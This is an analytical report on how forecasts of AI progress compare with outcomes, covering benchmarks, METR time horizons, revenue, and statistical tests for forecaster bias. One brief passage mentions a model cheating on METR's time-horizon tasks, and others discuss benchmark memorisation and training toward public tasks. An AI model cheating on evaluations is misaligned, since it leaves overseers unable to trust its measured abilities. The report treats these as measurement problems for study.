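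Old predictions of when general AI would arrive also can't provide a fair count of errors in each direction. A 1970 prediction that it would arrive by 1990 was clearly wrong, but a 1970 prediction of 2100 may yet prove far too pessimistic. Until general AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong, which is the reverse of the problem with LEAP's early results.

A few clear cases of forecasters expecting too much are enough to refute the claim that AI forecasts are always too low, but they can't show how often this happens, because they were chosen for having failed. Ford missed its 2021 deadline for a driverless car, while in that same year Hypermind's crowd expected far too little progress on MATH. *AI 2027* predicted a coding score that was too high and revenue that was too low.

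## What the errors have in common and what could explain them

Forecasters have expected both too little and too much, sometimes in the same survey.

| Forecasters | Forecast made | Outcome | Forecast compared with result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's crowd | 2021 | MATH and MMLU, 2022 | Far too low |
| Hypermind's crowd | 2021 | Two image and video benchmarks, 2022 | Close, one error each way |
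| Steinhardt | 2022 | MATH and MMLU, 2023 | Close, one error each way |
| Metaculus tournament | 2020–2022 | Benchmarks, 2021–2023 | Slightly too low |
| Metaculus tournament | 2020–2022 | Computing power, number of papers | Too high |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Benchmarks and Olympiad gold, 2025 | Far too low |
| Domain experts | 2022 | Benchmarks and Olympiad gold, 2025 | Too low, by less |
| Both groups | 2022 | Climate technology, 2024 | Far too high |
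| AI researchers | 2016–2024 | Date of general AI | Unknown, but dates moved earlier |
| AI Digest's readers | End of 2024 | Five benchmarks, 2025 | Mostly close, Cybench too low |
| AI Digest's readers | End of 2024 | AI companies' revenue, 2025 | About half the result |
| AI Digest's readers | End of 2024 | Public concern, 2025 | Too high |
| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | Too high |
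| LEAP experts | Late 2025 | Hard programming problems, 2026 | Too low |
| Biology experts and superforecasters | By early 2025 | Virology test | Far too low |
| Biology experts and superforecasters | Before the trial's results | Novices' laboratory work with AI | Far too high |

Forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue have mostly been too low, while those that depended on new equipment, public opinion or people's practical skills have mostly been too high. The clearest exception is SWE-bench Verified, on which both AI Digest's readers and the AI Futures Project expected higher scores in 2025 than models reached.

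AI also did better on some kinds of task than on others. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra checked ten predictions she had made in January. By August, AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a bit ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. Several systems had scored perfectly at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but she knew of no wedding that AI had organised on its own. She thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. However, she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

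Types of forecaster are harder to compare because the groups mostly answered different questions. In the 2022 tournament, which gives the clearest comparison, the superforecasters underestimated AI by more than the experts did. AI Digest's readers forecast benchmark results for 2025 more accurately than both groups, but they were forecasting one year ahead instead of nearly three.

The errors for 2025 were also smaller than those for 2022, measured by the share of the actual gain that forecasters expected. On MATH in 2022, Hypermind's crowd expected a rise from 7% to 12.7%, but the score reached 50.3%, so the crowd had expected only 13% of the gain. For 2025, AI Digest's respondents expected an average of 90% of the gain across five benchmarks: 57% on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, 94% on RE-Bench, 98% on FrontierMath and 127% on SWE-bench Verified.

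Some of that improvement came from people who answered after OpenAI announced o3. Those who answered before the announcement expected only about a fifth of the gain on FrontierMath. The errors have not shrunk steadily either, since the LEAP experts' forecast for hard programming problems was again much too low a year later.

### Staying close to current scores

People who estimate an unknown number often start from one they know and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A forecaster who anchors on the current record will expect too little progress on anything that improves quickly.

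Some of AI Digest's respondents seem to have done this. Epoch AI found that some explained their Cybench forecasts only by saying the benchmark was hard, without extrapolating from its past scores. The outdated revenue figure had a similar effect.

But anchoring should also have made forecasts of public concern too low, and they were too high. Respondents expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem to rise fivefold, and it rose by about half. The median respondent also expected the FrontierMath record to go from 2% to 40%. People are evidently willing to forecast large changes when they can imagine a reason for them. Anchoring better explains cases such as COCO, an image benchmark where Metaculus forecasters were almost certain the record would stand.

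### Progress along an S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. A simple model of this is

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where s is the score as a fraction of the maximum and x is an underlying ability that improves at a steady rate. If x rises by 1 every six months from −4, the score goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The first step adds 3 points and the fifth adds 23, although ability improved equally in both. Someone who extends the recent gain in points will therefore expect too little while the score is low and too much once it is past the middle.

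Many of the errors fit this pattern. Forecasts were too low for MATH when the record was 7%, for FrontierMath at 2%, for OSWorld at 24.5% and for Cybench at 35%. They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, where the record was already above 50%, and slightly too high in Steinhardt's second MATH forecast, made when the record was 50%. MMLU is an exception, because Hypermind's crowd forecast too low a score in 2022, when the record was already 67.5%.

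The crowd's original MATH forecasts had roughly the right shape but underestimated the speed of progress. The four medians correspond to x rising at a fairly steady 0.5 to 0.9 a year, so a failure to expect a curve cannot explain the error. The crowd expected x to rise by 2.7 over four years, but Minerva's record raised it by 2.6 in the first year.

Knowing about S-shaped curves can also lead to overestimates. Some of AI Digest's respondents had one in mind when they overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Such a curve is hard to use without knowing the highest achievable score, and some respondents seem not to have considered that limit. On RE-Bench, a few predicted scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum according to Epoch AI's calculation.

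### The best of many systems, and benchmarks as targets

Most benchmark questions ask for the highest score of any system, which will usually be well above the typical score. Suppose ten laboratories each produce a system whose score is a random draw from a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The median for a single laboratory is 50%, but the median for the best of the ten is 62%. A forecaster who bases the forecast on one laboratory's next model will therefore guess about 12 points too low.

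This mistake is possible, but there is little sign that it was common. Forecasters usually start from the current record, which is already the best result from many systems, and Epoch AI's summary of respondents' reasons doesn't mention it. It also can't explain the low revenue forecasts, because respondents were forecasting three companies' combined revenue.

Models may also improve faster on a benchmark once it exists, because laboratories can train for it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models find the faulty file from a bug report far more often in the software projects used by SWE-bench than in other projects, which suggests that they have memorised parts of those projects. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original time-horizon results for 2025 models depended heavily on just 14 tasks of one to four hours. The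 topics of those tasks were public, so a laboratory could have raised its result by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

Forecasters can allow for this. Several of AI Digest's respondents expected laboratories to focus on SWE-bench Verified, and their forecasts were too high. These forecasts, like the low ones for Cybench, were wrong partly because forecasters misjudged how companies would behave.

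### Ranges that were too narrow

In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. The questions included whether people could buy a robot to do their laundry and how much AI companies would be worth. Readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed that many of these ranges must be wrong, although it was too early to know the answers. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could give a range from 0 to 100%, but few did. Their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. If the readers had been calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would have contained the result.

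Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected general AI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. His test can detect overconfidence only when people disagree, so it would have found none if all his readers had given the same narrow range.

The study also doesn't show which side of a forecast range the results will fall on. Narrow ranges explain why surprises are frequent and large, but they produce a directional bias only in special cases, such as when a forecaster is too sure that a record will stand. Forecasters don't always make their ranges too narrow. AI Digest's respondents gave benchmark ranges of about the right width, though they were forecasting only one year ahead.

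### Whether trend extrapolation would have done better

METR's time horizons allow a direct test of mechanical forecasts, because they form a long series on one scale. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes for a 50% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it is

60 minutes × 2^(t/d).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

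| Assumed doubling time | Predicted time horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| Four months | 7.1 hours |
| 89 days | 14.8 hours |
| METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours |

The 207-day rate is close to the seven months in METR's first paper on time horizons (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). The paper noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls this speculative because only six data points supported it. METR calculated the 89-day rate in January 2026, using models released since 2024, so nobody could have used it a year earlier.

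Some people did use a faster trend at the time. In April 2025, a commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* calculated that if the time horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach 16 hours in about a year. In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. So extrapolating the trend worked very well or badly depending on which years of data the forecaster used.

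Changes in METR's methods make the comparison less precise. METR replaced its testing software and increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. These changes lowered its estimates for versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend steeper and shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%.

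The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it as 11 hours and 59 minutes, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes without the public tasks. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

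Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 207-day rate predicts 3.2 hours, which is below even the low end, so that rate was almost certainly too slow. The four-month rate may have been right, since its prediction almost exactly matches the result without the public tasks.

Extrapolation also requires a past trend, and many of the worst errors were on benchmarks that had none. FrontierMath, for example, had no trend to extrapolate while every score was near zero. Extrapolating from a long history can also fail. AI Digest's median respondent predicted that OpenAI's revenue would keep growing roughly as it had before, and that forecast was still far too low.

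### Missing an acceleration and ignoring a steady trend

Suppose an index of AI capability rises by 8 points a year until early 2024 and by 15 points a year after that. A forecast made in early 2024 that extends the old trend for two years will be 14 points too low. Changes of pace are hard to foresee, though a wide enough forecast range would include this result. Someone who has watched the index rise by 15 points a year for two years and still predicts 8 points a year is making a more avoidable mistake.

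The Epoch Capabilities Index started to rise faster around 2024, and its rate of increase has been fairly steady since. If the trend that Cotra extended in January 2026 had continued, the record would have reached about 164 by early September. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 was a little over two months ahead of that trend.

By 2026 a forecaster could therefore do reasonably well by extending the trend line, but many expected a slowdown. For example, the LEAP experts' forecast for the 80% time horizon implied a return to the old doubling time of about seven months. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the experts' forecast implied that the index would slow to about 9 points a year.

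Some forecasters had reasons to expect progress to slow. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Companies could not keep increasing thinking time at the same rate without many more chips, so analysts treated much of the gain as a one-off. They may have been right about thinking time, but other improvements followed.

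Forecasters can also adjust to a surprise and then be surprised again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than expected, and that Claude Opus 4.6 then beat the expectations formed after those releases. Similarly, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, only slightly above the long-run trend because she wasn't sure the faster recent pace would last. Two months later she thought it would exceed 100 hours.

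The newest measurements may show a second acceleration. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 since late 2024. The two use different data and periods, so the gap could easily be meaningless. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a larger change at Anthropic, whose internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

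Outsiders could not have seen all of this, because the Anthropic estimate includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one prominent forecaster had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

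The size and cause of the change are in dispute. METR acknowledges that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and he cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Readers can't easily check these claims, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

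The time-horizon series has become harder to use as a baseline. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

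### Why benchmark gains may not carry over to work

A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can grade, and such tasks are unusually tidy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its tasks have complete instructions and clear criteria for success. Employees usually rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of their employer's systems, and they often have to satisfy people instead of an automatic test. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result.

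The time horizon measure is also easy to misread. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes it as the amount of human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can work alone for two hours. A company may also need a much higher success rate. Margondai and colleagues cite a model in which the chance of failure is constant for each unit of task length. In this model, a system that completes half of all 16-hour tasks completes 80% of tasks lasting about five hours, and 99% of those lasting about 14 minutes. METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos was shorter than the model's five hours, at just over three hours.

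Measurements of real research work at OpenAI show much shorter time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of its AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

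If success falls with task length in the way METR assumes, these figures imply that the 50% time horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% time horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These are rough estimates, each based on two data points. The 80% figures also lie well outside the range of the data, though Naam's adjusted estimate for OpenAI is also 16 minutes. Naam concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, but at a 50% success rate, OpenAI's figures suggest that performance on real work was improving almost as fast as performance on benchmarks.

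The comparison has other weaknesses. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. An hour in OpenAI's data may therefore represent harder work than an hour in METR's. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If they gave them harder tasks, the success rate would understate progress.

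### Why revenue grew faster than expected

Forecasts of AI revenue were too low, even those made by people who expected rapid progress. They should have been too high if AI were improving on tests without becoming more useful.

One possible reason is that customers pay for help they have to check. Suppose a three-hour task is worth $450 and each AI attempt costs $80, including the time a person spends checking the result. At a 13% success rate, the average attempt loses about $22. At 23% it gains about $24, and at 46% it gains $127. The success rate doubles between the last two cases, but the benefit grows more than fivefold. A moderate improvement in ability can therefore turn a product that isn't worth buying into one that people use constantly, even if it still fails more than half the time.

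OpenAI's researchers behave as though they are past that point. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers build the product and do not pay for it, so customers may value it less.

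Revenue can also grow because more people use AI, even if the models do not improve. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly twice the share who had used personal computers three years after their introduction. They find little sign in labour-market data so far that people's roles have changed. High revenue shows that customers expect a benefit, but they may be experimenting or overestimating how much time they save.

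Progress was faster than expected when companies could deliver it over the internet, as with new models and subscriptions. It was slower than expected when it also required new equipment, practical skills or a change in public opinion. The errors therefore don't divide simply between tests and the real world. If these delivery requirements explain the errors, the LEAP experts' forecast for self-driving taxis in 2027 should prove too high.

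## How much the combined record proves

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high, so they are the best place to look for a directional bias. Combining several contests should help distinguish bias from luck, because four or five results can easily fall on the same side by chance, but a dozen are less likely to.

### A pooled test

The simplest way to combine the contests is to count how often the result beat the median forecast. This count tests for bias, not overconfidence, because forecast ranges that are too narrow on both sides do not affect it. The pooled count and the calculations based on it are this report's own arithmetic on published results, not figures the projects reported.

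| Forecasters | Questions | Results that beat the median |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's crowd, for 2022 | 4 | 3 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 4 | 4 |
| AI Digest's readers, for the end of 2025 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

The superforecasters' row is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's statement that the benchmark scores were higher than the superforecasters had anticipated, and on AI winning Olympiad gold before the earliest date in their 90% range.

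If forecasts are calibrated, each result is as likely to beat the median as to miss it, like a coin toss. Of the 8,192 equally likely outcomes of 13 tosses, 92 have 11 or more heads, a chance of 1.1%.

This is the chance of getting a count this lopsided if the forecasts were calibrated and the 13 questions were unrelated, not the chance that forecasters are unbiased. A low figure gives reason to doubt at least one of those assumptions, and the questions were certainly related.

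The count also depends on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, where the results barely beat the forecasts. If both had ended slightly lower, 9 of the 13 results would have beaten the median, and a count at least that high would happen by chance 13% of the time. If Google had also published Minerva a day later, the count would have been 8, and the probability 29%. But a count gives the 37.6-point miss on MATH the same weight as the 0.7-point miss on FrontierMath, so it leaves out the strongest evidence against the forecasters.

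### Thirteen questions that are worth about five

One good language model raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so several misses can have a single cause. Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several members of each household, who tend to share opinions. They work out an effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r).

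Here n is the number of questions, m is the average number in a group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0, every question counts in full. If r is 1, each group counts as one question.

The pool has 13 questions in three groups, so the average group size, m, is 4.33. With a correlation of 0.5, two results in the same group would fall on the same side of their medians 75% of the time. The effective sample size is then 13 ÷ 2.67, or about 5. The nearest equivalent of 11 out of 13 is 4 out of 5, and chance alone would produce 4 or more out of 5 about 19% of the time.

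Rounding to whole questions makes that figure somewhat too high. A more exact calculation gives just under 10%. It keeps all 13 results but lets each group's chance of beating the median vary enough to produce the same correlation. By either method, the evidence is much weaker than 1.1% suggests.

Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.5 is only an assumption. Epoch AI finds that models' scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with their scores on the other three benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, perhaps because all five partly measure one underlying ability. But forecast errors can be less alike than scores. The survey respondents' forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench, although a better model would score higher on both.

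The groups are also linked. MATH and MMLU each appear twice, and the superforecasters changed their MATH forecasts because of the same Minerva result that had surprised Hypermind's crowd. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. At least one participant cited Hypermind's errors and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" Such a warning should have made another low forecast less likely, so the superforecasters' errors add evidence beyond the crowd's.

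The errors are also linked across groups. The same advances in mathematical reasoning probably helped AI win Olympiad gold and raise the FrontierMath record. If every pair of the 13 results had a correlation of 0.5, not just pairs within the same group, the pool would provide less evidence than two independent questions.

The same doubt applies to forecasts of general AI. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this a stronger signal because they regard the methods as independent, but they also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

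### Bias compared with calibration

A count that is unlikely under calibration might be unlikely under bias too, so it helps to compare the two directly. Suppose that bias means results beat the median 75% of the time. The evidence then favours bias over calibration by

(0.75¹¹ × 0.25²) ÷ 0.5¹³ = 21.6,

or about 22 to 1. With 4 out of 5 instead of 11 out of 13, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

These ratios show how far someone should change their mind, and the answer depends on what they believed before.

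| Earlier belief that forecasts are biased | After evidence of 22 to 1 | After evidence of 2.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 39% |
| 50% | 96% | 72% |
| 80% | 99% | 91% |

Evidence of 22 to 1 would persuade most sceptics, but after evidence of 2.5 to 1 a sceptic can reasonably still have doubts, though with less confidence in them.

The ratios also depend on the assumed size of the bias. If progress exceeds biased forecasts 60% of the time instead of 75%, the evidence favours bias by 4.8 to 1 before the correction for related questions and 1.7 to 1 after it. With the correction, the ratio is at most 2.6 to 1 for any size of bias.

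Both calculations assume that a bias would affect every benchmark equally. But forecasters may underestimate progress only while scores are low, as the S-shaped curve would suggest, and we cannot distinguish this from a general bias using a single count. The pool contains no questions about revenue, adoption or the arrival of general AI, so it is not evidence about forecasts of those.

### Which forecasts people count

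The result depends on which forecasts are included. For the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2023, Hypermind's crowd was too low on both, while Steinhardt was too low on one and too high on the other. Adding the crowd's two forecasts to the pool makes 13 of 15 too low. If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, the probability of at least that many being too low would be 0.4%. Adding Steinhardt's two instead makes it 12 of 15, with a probability of 1.8%. Adding only the 69 results that Prieto analysed makes it 42 of 82, almost exactly half, because forecasts of computing power and publication counts tended to be too high.

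It matters more when people choose the test cases than which ones they choose. If organisers pick a hard new benchmark before anyone knows the outcome, they can't make calibrated forecasters look biased, because such forecasters allow for how quickly hard new benchmarks tend to improve. The choice only limits the kinds of progress that the result covers. People who choose cases after the outcomes are known can make unbiased forecasts look biased.

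Suppose that forecasters make 100 calibrated forecasts of AI progress. About 20 results will land in the fastest fifth of their forecast distributions and about 20 in the slowest fifth. If writers describe half of these fast surprises but only a tenth of the slow ones, readers will hear of ten fast surprises and two slow ones. Twelve flips of a fair coin would give at least ten heads only about 2% of the time, so readers unaware of the selective reporting would think they had strong evidence that forecasters underestimate progress.

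Retelling can have a similar effect. Grey and Segerie write that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, citing Steinhardt's 2023 review. But Steinhardt describes this there as his impression from the year before, and reports that in the new results experts instead did better than generalists.

A forecasting test can also seem fair when the forecaster had access to the outcome. An AI system tested on questions that have already resolved may have read the answers in its training text or found them in a web search. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that several papers claim AI beats superforecasters based on its better results on such questions. Analysts have a similar advantage when they pick a trend line today and check how well it would have predicted last year's results.

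Vague predictions leave the most room for generous grading. Readers of *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts for later checking, asked where the 2035 date on a prediction from the research group Forethought came from. One reader understood Forethought to expect a century of progress in the decade after transformative AI arrives, not in the decade after the prediction. Another forecaster gave several technical developments about a 75% chance of happening by February 2026. A commenter later listed papers that continued the trend, but was unsure whether the closest match would work in a model as large as GPT-4. That forecast could count as a success or a failure, depending on how strict the judge is.

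### Changing tests and few sources

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa audits the public data on AI progress as it stood on 12 August 2026. He had set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data could not support the analysis without strong assumptions. For example, he wanted to relate the computing power used to train each system with its METR time horizon, but only seven of his 62 systems had both numbers.

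New versions of a test can change its scale. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its time-horizon test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If a forecaster correctly expected a fourfold rise on the old version, the rise on the new version would be about 5.3-fold, and the forecast would wrongly look too low.

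Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR. He calculates that the record is equivalent to only 1.85 equally large sources, in the same sense as an effective sample size. Results from one organisation can share flaws in their tasks and methods, so they do not confirm each other as separate studies would.

The 73% figure probably overstates the problem. Costa chose systems partly for an analysis that needed METR's results, and he seems to count two results for each of 26 systems, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. The audit is also one researcher's preprint about a selected sample, and its comparison of test versions uses very few systems.

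Changes to the tests are the bigger concern for the 13 pooled results. These results cover 11 measures, and only RE-Bench comes from METR. But OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks between the forecast and the result, so the two are hard to compare.

Sometimes analysts cannot measure the outcome well enough to grade a forecast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that language-model algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, but the studies it cites are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over three years, that range compounds to between 8-fold and 216-fold, so a forecast of a 27-fold improvement could be far too low, far too high or exactly right.

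### A test that could settle the question

A fair test needs enough questions to detect a bias if there is one. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a share p of results beats the median, the number of independent questions required is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))².

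The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power.

| Results above and below the median | Independent questions needed | Questions needed if they are as related as those in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 29 | about 77 |
| 65% and 35% | 85 | about 227 |
| 60% and 40% | 194 | about 517 |

With 13 independent questions, the test would detect a 65% to 35% skew only 11% of the time. With five, it could never reach the usual 5% threshold, because even with no bias, all five results would fall on the same side 6% of the time. The lack of conclusive evidence so far therefore doesn't suggest that forecasters are unbiased.

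Each contest in the pool provides about as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions, so reaching 85 independent questions would take more than 50 similar contests. Organisers would learn more by spreading questions over many subjects and dates than by adding more benchmarks to the same survey. They could also manage with fewer questions by collecting full distributions, which show how far each result was from the median as well as on which side. If the forecasts are bell curves of the right width but centred too low, a test of the average outcome percentile needs about 56 questions to detect the same bias.

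The organisers should choose questions by a fixed rule, so that nobody can favour subjects where a surprise seems likely. ForecastBench already partly does this. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench's software takes some questions from prediction markets, generates others from databases of economic, financial and conflict data, and regularly samples new rounds. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) adds that a public leaderboard is updated as the questions resolve.

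Even with a fixed rule, people can dispute the questions, because someone still has to choose the databases. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that a new round of human forecasts would not fix what the company regards as ForecastBench's fundamental flaw. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, and it admits that its own evidence, which comes from client work, is a small sample. A test for bias in AI forecasts should set in advance how many questions concern benchmarks, revenue, adoption, infrastructure and practical skills, and report each category separately so that opposite errors do not cancel out.

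The rules for deciding outcomes must also be complete before the forecasts begin. Soon after the official MATH record for June 2023 was set at 69.6%, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Readers of *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether such scores should count in future. One objected that a program can solve many competition problems by trying 1,000 possible answers, so the test would no longer measure problem-solving. In a comment in early 2022, he had pointed to a ban on calculators, but the later question may not have included it. Leaving out such a rule could change the recorded result by almost 15 points.

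Someone independent should measure the outcomes in forecasting contests. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. This doesn't prove that the score was wrong, but a forecasting contest shouldn't have to rely on a score produced under such an arrangement.

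The organisers should publish a trend forecast for every question, calculated by a rule they choose beforehand. If results exceed the human forecasts but not the trend, forecasters expected a slowdown that did not happen, and if results exceed both, progress accelerated.

Metaculus has shown how to choose the analysis in advance. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking and beyond* (2024) set out how Metaculus would pick a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, to compare with professional human forecasters once all the questions had resolved. Testing many bots separately would have increased the risk of false alarms. With 34 independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 83%. *Can AI Outpredict Humans* reports that Metaculus kept to its plan, and that the professionals did significantly better than the team of bots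 on 113 questions. Metaculus had seen some early results when it proposed the method, so the plan was not completely blind.

A test of AI forecasts would need the same commitment, plus a promise to publish every result, including the unremarkable ones, on a set date. The remaining questions from the 2022 tournament cannot replace such a test. The next group resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts, so they will provide little evidence about near-term bias.

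### Whether to raise forecasts now

People who use forecasts cannot wait for 85 independent results. Suppose a forecaster's prediction for a benchmark score is a bell curve with a median of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 points. If results beat such medians 75% of the time, the curve is centred about 5.4 points too low, and the median should be 65.4%. But if the original forecast was calibrated, raising it by that much would make it about 5.4 points too high.

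A smaller adjustment allows for both possibilities. Someone who started at even odds and accepts that the evidence favours bias by 2.5 to 1 is now 72% sure that the bias exists. To minimise the expected squared error, they should make 72% of the full adjustment, which raises the median to 63.9%. Someone who started out 20% sure should raise it only to about 62%.

A correction based on the errors in one forecasting contest can fail in the next. Hypermind's crowd forecasts were too low by an average of 11.6 points across its four benchmarks in 2022. Adding 11.6 points to AI Digest's 2025 forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages would have had these effects.

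| Benchmark | Original error in points | Error after adding 11.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 too high | 18.7 too high |
| Cybench | 20.0 too low | 8.4 too low |
| OSWorld | 12.6 too low | 1.0 too low |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 too low | 10.9 too high |
| Average size of error | 10.1 | 9.8 |

The correction would have improved two forecasts and worsened two others, barely reducing the average error. Half the correction would have given the same average error but reduced the largest miss from 20 points to 14.2. This modest benefit favors a small adjustment over a large one.

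Raising a forecast to account for past underestimates also risks correcting twice, because some forecasters have read about those surprises and already raised their numbers. The AI Digest respondents who answered after o3 expected too much on FrontierMath, so raising their forecasts further would have made them worse. Before adjusting a forecast, readers can check whether the forecaster's reasoning already mentions earlier underestimates.

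The case for adjusting forecasts upward is strongest for new benchmarks with low scores, where the largest misses occurred. It is weak for benchmarks where scores are already near the maximum, and the record does not support adjusting forecasts about public opinion or new equipment. Revenue forecasts have also been too low, but that evidence comes from very few companies and years.

Being unprepared for fast progress could be worse than preparing too early. People who want to take precautions can prepare for the fast end of a forecast without raising its median. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where planners prepare responses to serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They recommend choosing events that would trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.
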